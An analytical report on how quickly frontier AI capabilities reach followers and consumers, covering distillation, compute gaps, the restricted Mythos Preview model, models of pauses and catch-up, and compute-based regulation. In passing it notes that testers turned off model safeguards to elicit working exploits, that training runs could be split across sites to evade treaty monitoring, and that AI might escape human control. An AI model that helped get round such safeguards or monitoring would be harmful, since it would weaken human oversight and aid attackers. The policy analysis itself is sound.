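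User data could remain a barrier for as long as the leaders have more customers, but nobody has published a measurement of how much capability it adds. Cursor valued its users' sessions enough to model its training tasks on them. But Chinese companies have become strong at coding with far less foreign business use than OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert adds that if user data becomes important for improving models, followers could benefit from releasing new models faster, because they would start collecting the data sooner.

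Some results also depend on how much compute a developer or customer can use to run the model. Repeated attempts can compensate for a model's unreliability. K3 finished the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, a user would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two for a model that succeeds seven times out of ten.

AISI estimates that one full attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude Opus models. If K3 cost the same as GLM-5.2 and the best closed model the same as Opus, K3's 22 attempts would cost about $1,000 and the closed model's two attempts $170. An attacker could easily pay either sum. But the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, an attacker who fails once might not get another try. Retrying also works poorly for a research report or a legal opinion, because someone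 has to read every version to find the good one.

At larger scale, the difference in chips matters more. scaling01 points out that two countries might have equally good models, but the one with more and newer chips can run more copies at higher speed. Benchmarks usually don't measure this, but Z.ai ran one timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Better methods do not remove this disadvantage, because the leader can use them too. A shortage of chips for running models therefore looks like the most lasting of the resource barriers. It limits how much work a follower can do with a capability, even after replicating it.

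### Withheld models and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

A capability can also stay exclusive because its developer does not offer it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected outside organisations, so followers could read about its results but could not open thousands of accounts to collect its answers. The newsletter TheWhiteBox reports that Epoch AI found Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber security, mainly because of its skill at developing attacks.

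The restriction partly continued after Fable 5's public launch in June. American companies put extra safeguards on their public models to stop them from helping with attacks, so UK AISI and CAISI had to test versions without these safeguards to measure what the models could do. A follower could collect ordinary coding answers from the public versions but far fewer working attacks. This fits K3's July results, which were close to the frontier in coding but far from it on ExploitBench. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot had not yet trained K3 much on attacks.

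Restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations did not stop OpenAI from matching it on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as that limited release and scored 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI must have developed these skills independently, because it had no time to copy them. But GPT-5.5 remained well behind at developing attacks, scoring 41% on ExploitBench against Mythos Preview's 57%.

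Whether open-weight models have matched Mythos Preview depends on the skill.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Best open-weight result | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ability, Progress Index | About the level of Fable 5 (estimate) | K3.1 Pro, level with Fable 5.1, November | Probably, after 7 months |
| Finishing the simulated network attack | 6 of 10 attempts | K3, 1 of 10 attempts, July | Once, but not reliably |
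| ExploitBench | 57% | GLM-5.3, 54%, August | Nearly |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 165 | GLM-5.3, 160, October | No |

The seven months run from 7 April to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The gap is a little over eight months if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff had access. The first row combines scaling01's estimate that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5 with Raschka's comparison of K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1, so it is less certain than a direct test would be. The network attack result comes from a later version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, that version also completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten attempts. The ExploitBench figures come from different testers.

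The top score on Epoch AI's cyber index had meanwhile risen 14 points in about half a year, from 157 in March to 171, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first. If open-weight models improved at that pace, they would cover the five points between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in roughly two months.

Cyber capabilities may take longer to replicate because some followers have decided not to try. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data and environments it used to train K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). China's government had just proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware. Z.ai was less restrictive with GLM-5.3. It first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly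 as good at hacking* (2026), but planned from the start to publish the weights. Part of the cyber gap therefore exists by followers' choice, and a single capable developer that chooses differently could close it for everyone who downloads its model.

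## How long a lead lasts when the leader slows down or speeds up

The budget formula gives the time until a follower can afford a capability level the leader has already reached, but it leaves out what the leader does in the meantime. Followers learn from the leader through distillation and other routes, so they gradually have less to learn if the leader stops advancing, and more if it speeds up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this effect in a model of whether rival countries could agree to pause AI development.

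### When the leader stops

In Gan's model, a follower's capability rises each month by

a + δG

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion includes every route by which methods, data and know-how reach the follower.

Suppose a is 0.25 index points a month and δ is 0.1. A follower 10 points behind gains 0.25 points a month from its own research and 1 point from diffusion. If the leader also advances at 1.25 points a month, the gap stays at 10 points and the follower lag is 10 / 1.25, or eight months.

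If the leader now halts, the follower needs 16 months to draw level. After eight months, when it might be expected to have caught up, it is still 3.1 points behind. It slows down as it gets closer because it gains less from diffusion. At a gap of 5 points, diffusion adds only half a point a month, and near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research.

The general result follows from the same reasoning. Once the leader has stopped, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG, so after t months it is

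G(t) = (G + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

where G on the right is the gap on the day the leader halted. Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was G / (a + δG). Dividing T by this lag gives a ratio that depends only on u = δG/a, which compares diffusion with the follower's own research:

T / lag = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) / u

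Without diffusion, the ratio is 1, and a follower eight months behind catches up in eight months. In the example, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2.

### A calibration built on judgments

In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead and could halt for 12 months before the follower caught up. That ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. In a fuller version of the model, where research speeds up as chips and AI tools improve, the share is 81% and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

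The six months and the 12 months are judgments rather than measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, and the 80% is the diffusion share they imply. The group gave a range of four to eight months for the lead. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, a four-month lead implies a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

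A six-month lead is reasonable, since it is close to the recent lag for followers that have to match the leader's score outright. The 12-month catch-up time is harder to defend. It implies that the follower's own research would run at only 13% of the leader's pace if both had equally capable models. In Gan's model, a follower with 1.7% of the leader's compute could reach that pace.

Leading followers probably have more compute than that. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese lab would then work at 53% of that pace. Gan recalculated the catch-up time for several such speeds, always with a six-month lead.

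| Follower's own research speed (leader = 100%) | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months |

A follower at 53% of the leader's research pace would need about seven months to catch up. The compute gap between individual companies can be much wider, such as the 23-fold gap between OpenAI and Z.ai. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower that far behind in compute would move at 21% of the leader's pace and need about 10 months. On this evidence, a leader six months ahead could halt for roughly seven to ten months before losing its lead.

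### A leader that keeps moving

When the leader advances at v points a month, the gap grows by v and shrinks by a + δG. It stops changing when the two are equal, at a resting gap of

G = (v − a) / δ

The follower then moves as fast as the leader, so dividing the gap by v gives the lag:

lag = (1 − a/v) / δ

With a still at 0.25 and δ at 0.1, different speeds give these results.

| Leader's speed (points a month) | Resting gap | Lag | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
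|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1.25 | 10 points | 8 months | 16 months |
| 2.5 | 22.5 points | 9 months | 23 months |
| 5 | 47.5 points | 9.5 months | 30 months |

If the leader doubles its speed from 1.25 to 2.5 points a month, its lead in time grows by only one month, but its lead in capability more than doubles. However fast the leader goes, its lead in time stays below 1/δ, which is 10 months here, because a wider gap gives the follower more to learn through diffusion. The lead in capability has no such cap, because a faster leader gains more points in each month of its lead.

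The extra points could matter a great deal, even though the lag grows only from eight months to nine. If five points on Epoch AI's index still double the length of task a model can complete, a leader 10 points ahead can handle tasks four times as long as the follower can, and a leader 22.5 points ahead about 23 times as long.

The cap holds only if the follower absorbs the same share of the gap however wide the gap becomes. That probably stops being true at some point, because the follower has too few chips to use everything it learns. If diffusion can never add more than 1.5 points a month, for example, the follower can advance by at most 1.75 points a month. Against a leader advancing by 2.5, its lag then grows by about 3.6 months every year without limit.

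If the leader halves δ to 0.05 by guarding its methods and blocking distillation, the cap doubles to 20 months. At 1.25 points a month, the resting gap becomes 20 points and the lag 16 months, though the follower would take years to fall that far back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months for Chinese models facing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

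### AI that speeds up AI research

Leading companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for their next models, so the leader may be speeding up. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing.

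METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×. The estimate was 1.9× on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4×. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

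Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

Suppose the leader in the example had been advancing at 1.25 points a month and then sped up by a factor within METR's range. At 1.3 times the old speed, the resting gap would be about 14 points and the lag 8.5 months. At three times the old speed, the gap would be 35 points and the lag 9.3 months. The uncertainty about acceleration therefore changes the lag by less than a month but the gap by a factor of two and a half.

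A leader might pull away because it can use its best model in research before releasing it, as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. At that rate, if the leader's unreleased model is five points better than the best model its followers can use, the leader's research is about 1.5 times as productive as theirs (1.09^5). With a 10-point gap, it is about 2.4 times as productive. A leader with more compute can also run more copies of its model.

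Faster research then widens the gap, which increases the leader's advantage in research. This could accelerate progress without additional chips or researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such an acceleration would require each index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point raises it by 9%, though they think this figure has been rising.

Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The result depends most on how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed set of tasks. The acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Much of the uncertainty about whether a leader could break away therefore comes from the wide range of published efficiency estimates.

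Parrack calls the American lead illusory if a rival can steal a model's weights or copy its secrets overnight. In the example, a theft would cut the gap to zero at once. If the leader continued at 2.5 points a month and the follower learned no more than usual, half of the 22.5-point gap would return in about seven months. But the follower could use the stolen model for its own research, so the gap would probably return more slowly.

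Anthropic is also trying to prevent smaller leaks. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." It evidently believes details about its research methods would help its rivals.

Rivals are automating their research as well. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2% of working days, rising to 8% a year later. Followers can also automate their research with the leaders' public models or with open-weight ones. The lag formula depends on the ratio a/v, so if automation doubles both the leader's speed and the follower's own research, the lag stays at eight months, but the gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

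A shortage of compute could slow automated research. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, and some of the best methods help only in large training runs. Epoch AI finds this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration. A compute bottleneck would slow the leader but wouldn't necessarily help its followers, since they have fewer chips.

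Public scores do not yet show leaders widening their lead. If the leader in the example doubled its speed, the gap would grow by more than half within six months. Anthropic sped up around October 2025, but the gap between open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index stayed between about 5 and 9 points in 2026. Followers may have sped up too, or some of the leaders' gains may be in models they have not released.

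The lag is a poor early warning because, in this model, it falls at first when the leader speeds up. The wider gap gives the follower more to learn while it is still covering ground the leader crossed at the old, slower speed. After the leader's speed doubles, the lag drops from 8 months to about 6.4 within half a year and takes 16 months to return to 8. During that time the gap grows from 10 points to 20.

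### Slowing down on purpose

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and others in the industry soon supported the idea. A common objection is that a leader that slowed down would lose its lead within a few months, because its followers are only a few months behind.

By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December. If its developer relied entirely on its own research and kept up its pace, it would catch a halted leader in about three months. If diffusion supplied 80% of its progress, it would need about six months. The measured lag is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to predict how long a halted leader would stay ahead.

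tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those built with domestic chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models. They give distillation particular attention because its influence is plausibly large and companies could do something about it.

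Some of what a follower gets from the United States would keep its value during a pause. The follower would gain less from distilling a halted leader's models as it got closer, but smuggled chips would remain just as useful for its own research. In Gan's terms, those chips belong in a, even though they come from abroad. A forecast that put them in δ would understate the risk of a pause.

The lag can also mislead during a slowdown. Suppose the leader in the example cuts its speed from 1.25 to 0.5 points a month.

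| Time since the leader slowed down | Gap | Lag | Catch-up time if the leader halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 10 points | 8.0 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6.6 points | 8.9 months | 13 months |
| 12 months | 4.8 points | 9.5 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 3.2 points | 6.4 months | 8 months |
| Eventually | 2.5 points | 5.0 months | 7 months |

The lag grows for most of the first year, even as the leader loses more than half of its lead in capability. A government that tracked only the lag could conclude that slowing down had done the leader no harm.

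Still, the follower never overtakes the leader in this example, because the leader gains 0.5 points a month and the follower could gain only 0.25 on its own. A leader keeps some lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could alone. In Gan's calibration, that takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with the 50% it would normally spend on capability research. The 0.86% is so low because the calibrated follower does so little research of its own. With Parrack's 3.5-fold difference in compute, the same formula gives about 14%.

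Even 14% would leave the leader a lot of compute for other purposes. Parrack argues on similar grounds that the United States has room to slow down, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute. The United States could match or exceed China's research speed with part of that compute and spend the rest on safety, security and running models. The argument depends on export controls holding and on American labs protecting their models from theft.

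#### How a pause changes over time

A complete halt becomes riskier the longer it lasts, because the follower keeps adding chips. Gan considers a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before breaking the agreement, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the capability gap has not changed. For a follower that relies entirely on its own research, the catch-up time falls from 6 months to 1.7 over the same two years.

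A leader that is overtaken during a pause can regain the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader observes a 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the start and passes it after 12 months. When the pause ends, the leader restarts with three years' worth of extra chips and, in month 39.6, becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader recovers because the follower's research is slow, so a follower with more compute might stay ahead.

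Governments could lengthen the catch-up time before a pause. Halving the rate of diffusion extends it from 12 months to 14.9 in Gan's calibration, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Better security at the leading labs would reduce diffusion, and tighter chip controls would mainly slow the follower's own research.

Gan also asks how long both countries would keep paying for the inspections needed to deter cheating. Inspectors have to find a violation before the cheating country catches up, so a shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring. In the main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after about 19 months of pause. If monitoring cost half as much, it would remain worthwhile for almost 32 months. Gan invented the values for each country's gains and losses, so these dates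 show which conditions matter and are not a forecast for a real treaty.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder among companies as well. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the leader's best choice can be to pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. But if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that abandons the slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to do so. Long gaps between finishing a model and releasing it therefore make a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain.

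The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes deliberately giving up much of the lead. Countries would make all AI research public, let dozens of companies reach the frontier and delay superintelligence until 2040. A country that started level with its rival would move ahead as soon as it cheated, so such a pause could not rely on the time a follower needs to catch up. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can work only if a cheater needs a substantial lead before it gains a decisive advantage. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts about a year if the required lead is equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress, but neither country has a reason to sign if six months' worth is enough.

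## From first appearance to wide availability

The nearest followers, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, trail the frontier by a few months. Most companies, universities and individuals have far less money than these developers. They get a capability either when they can afford to train a model that has it or when someone else gives them one.

### Three developers with different budgets

Pilz and colleagues show how the access effect (more developers can reach a given level) and the performance effect (each developer can reach a higher one) interact by imagining a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor can do so first, then the company, and finally the individual.

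The original example has no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the capability initially costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls tenfold a year. The large investor always spends $100 million, the company $10 million and the individual $10,000.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can train it | What the investor's $100 million buys, at year-0 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | $100 million |
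| 1 | $100 million | The investor | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | The investor and the company | $10 billion |
| 5 | $10,000 | All three | $10 trillion |

When the company reaches the capability in year 2, the investor can already afford a training run that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The company has to wait another year for whatever new capabilities that run produces.

The investor keeps its advantage only until performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in handwritten digit recognition. Even then, the investor may keep its customers because it has built the model into products they already use. In algorithmic trading, by contrast, a tiny advantage over a rival can be worth a lot.

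The example also assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions make the investor's lead look too small, because large developers have increased their spending fastest and keep some of their methods secret. The third makes it look too large, because it leaves out open-weight models.

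### Frontier performance on consumer hardware

The best estimate of how soon frontier performance reaches consumer hardware comes from Epoch AI, using data up to August 2025. The best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 (then under $2,500), matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

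Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result also suggests a longer lag, since it is based on people's preferences rather than a fixed set of questions.

A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The RTX 5090 has about 29.8 GiB. A model with 40 billion parameters, compressed to roughly half a byte each, takes up 20 GiB, and its cache of the text and the supporting software need almost 9 GiB more, so it fits. But a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 GiB for the cache, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

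Small models have continued to improve. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that runs at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model's score on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up only 15 GB, scored 46. GPT-5.2, released about four months before Qwen3.6 27B, had led the index with 51.

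These scores come from full-size versions running in data centres. Compressing a model to fit on a laptop typically lowers its score by one to three points, and sometimes more. The comparison therefore suggests a lag of more than four months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's range but does not confirm it.

Larger models may take longer to shrink. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 gaming card will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. American government testers found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, so on that forecast GPT-5.2's abilities would take about two years to reach a gaming card. The investor Tunguz gives 23 months between GPT-4o and a phone-sized model with the same score on the coding test HumanEval, but one test is weak evidence that the two models are equally useful.

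Training a model on a single chip is much further off than running one. An H100 working for a year at a quarter of its peak speed performs about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. If a capability first takes 10^26 FLOP to train, a single H100 could replicate it in a year-long run after about four years if the compute required falls 10× a year, or almost nine years if it falls 3× a year. Individuals get capabilities within about a year because companies with much larger budgets train the models and release the weights.

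### What falling costs do to compute limits

Governments often use training compute to decide which models to regulate, as the European Union does in its AI Act. A fixed compute limit can cover a capability when it first appears but miss it a few years later, when training it takes less compute. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train and gives the number of H100s needed to train it in three months.

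| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after three years | H100s for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10^26 FLOP | 52,000 |
| 3× | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,900 |
| 10× | 10^23 FLOP | 52 |
| 20× | 10^22 FLOP | 7 |

This has probably happened already. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-5 (an estimated 6.6 × 10^25) but not Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24), which came close to matching GPT-5 within six months.

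*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how falling compute requirements would affect an international agreement to restrain AI. Under the proposed agreement, governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett cites rates of decline in compute requirements of 3× to 60× a year and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer GPU were enough, the approach would probably become infeasible.

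Barnett also argues that governments would have to act before anyone trained a dangerous model. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training can run on just a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about 1 TB, and a country that deleted a model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained.

Monitoring would also have to cover smaller sites if developers learned to divide a training run among them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of splitting a site of 100,000 H100s into 20 sites of 5,000 each. A government trying to break a treaty could easily accept a 30% higher cost to do this. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little for its power use to reveal it. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips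 from the factory instead of searching for data centres.

Better methods alone would make one such site enough. After about two years of progress at 3× a year, or one year at 10×, 5,000 H100s running at a quarter of peak speed could complete the task that originally took 10^26 FLOP in three months.

#### Whether watching the largest developers is enough

The performance effect partly addresses this problem. If the largest investors usually discover new capabilities first, a government can look for new dangers by watching a few companies. Pilz and colleagues think overseeing those companies can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Scher and Thiergart agree that watching the largest users of compute may be enough when a policy concerns only the highest capabilities at a given date. A handful of American companies have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since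 2023, which supports this view.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner resolves much of the disagreement by distinguishing policies that target the frontier, wherever it happens to be, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A compute limit aimed at the frontier can rise as the leaders use more compute, but one aimed at a fixed capability has to fall as that capability takes less compute to replicate, so it covers more people every year.

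Oversight of the largest developers can still miss capable or dangerous models. A rule covering only training runs at least as large as GPT-4.5's would probably not have covered GPT-5, a more capable model. Specialised models can also be dangerous at a small scale. Pilz and colleagues point out that DeepMind's AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and that tools like it could help someone design a biological weapon.

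People can also find new uses for a model after its release. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two publicly available models, to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's discoveries of software flaws. Provos added a harness, software that organises a model's work. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, but his work shows that a model's abilities can grow without new training.

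Barnett recommends acting early, since nobody can identify when restraint will become impossible. Governments could start locating existing chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, require new chips to report their location, and make developers disclose what their models can do. These measures would allow AI development to continue for now, but they would do little to keep an open-weight model away from criminals after its release.

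Toner argues that trying to prevent that kind of spread indefinitely would become invasive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that such a policy depends on a single chokepoint, whereas society can spread its defences widely. These objections are convincing for ordinary misuse but weaker against Barnett's proposal, which is also meant to prevent AI systems from escaping human control. Toner says the argument does not apply to that danger.

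### Time to prepare

A dangerous capability usually spreads after the leaders discover it, so other people have some time to prepare. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. Developers can extend it by delaying the release of powerful models, and researchers by testing for dangerous abilities earlier.

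*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts preparations into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For hacking, these could include denying suspected criminals access to the AI, fixing vulnerable software and keeping backups.

Anthropic tried to create such a period with Mythos Preview, which about 50 partners used to find flaws in important software. By May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The May figures in the table come from a message posted to the security site Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public record (2026). They cover flaws found by all Claude models.

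| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of flaws with a fix doubled, the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some fixes and some of its unchecked reports are false alarms. But its models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

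The main constraint is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In August, four months after the partners got access to Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced an open-weight model that nearly matched it at developing attacks.

Organisations that control their own software did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers may need far longer than the few months that can be enough for a company with paid engineers.

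Users then have to install the fixes, which can show attackers where the flaw was. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview produced 16 working attacks on known flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours. Anthropic's public models also produced some when testers turned off their safeguards. Anyone who takes weeks to install an update is exposed during that time, even if the developer wrote the fix early.

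Epoch AI found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who reported experiencing a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring, but the period was short, and a survey of individuals would probably miss attacks on companies or infrastructure.

Preparation may be harder in biology than in software. A leader can use its better model to repair software before others can attack it with weaker models, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable biological model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Much of that would take longer than the 6 to 12 months it has taken for models that run on a gaming card to match frontier performance, so governments would have to start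 before the first dangerous model appeared.
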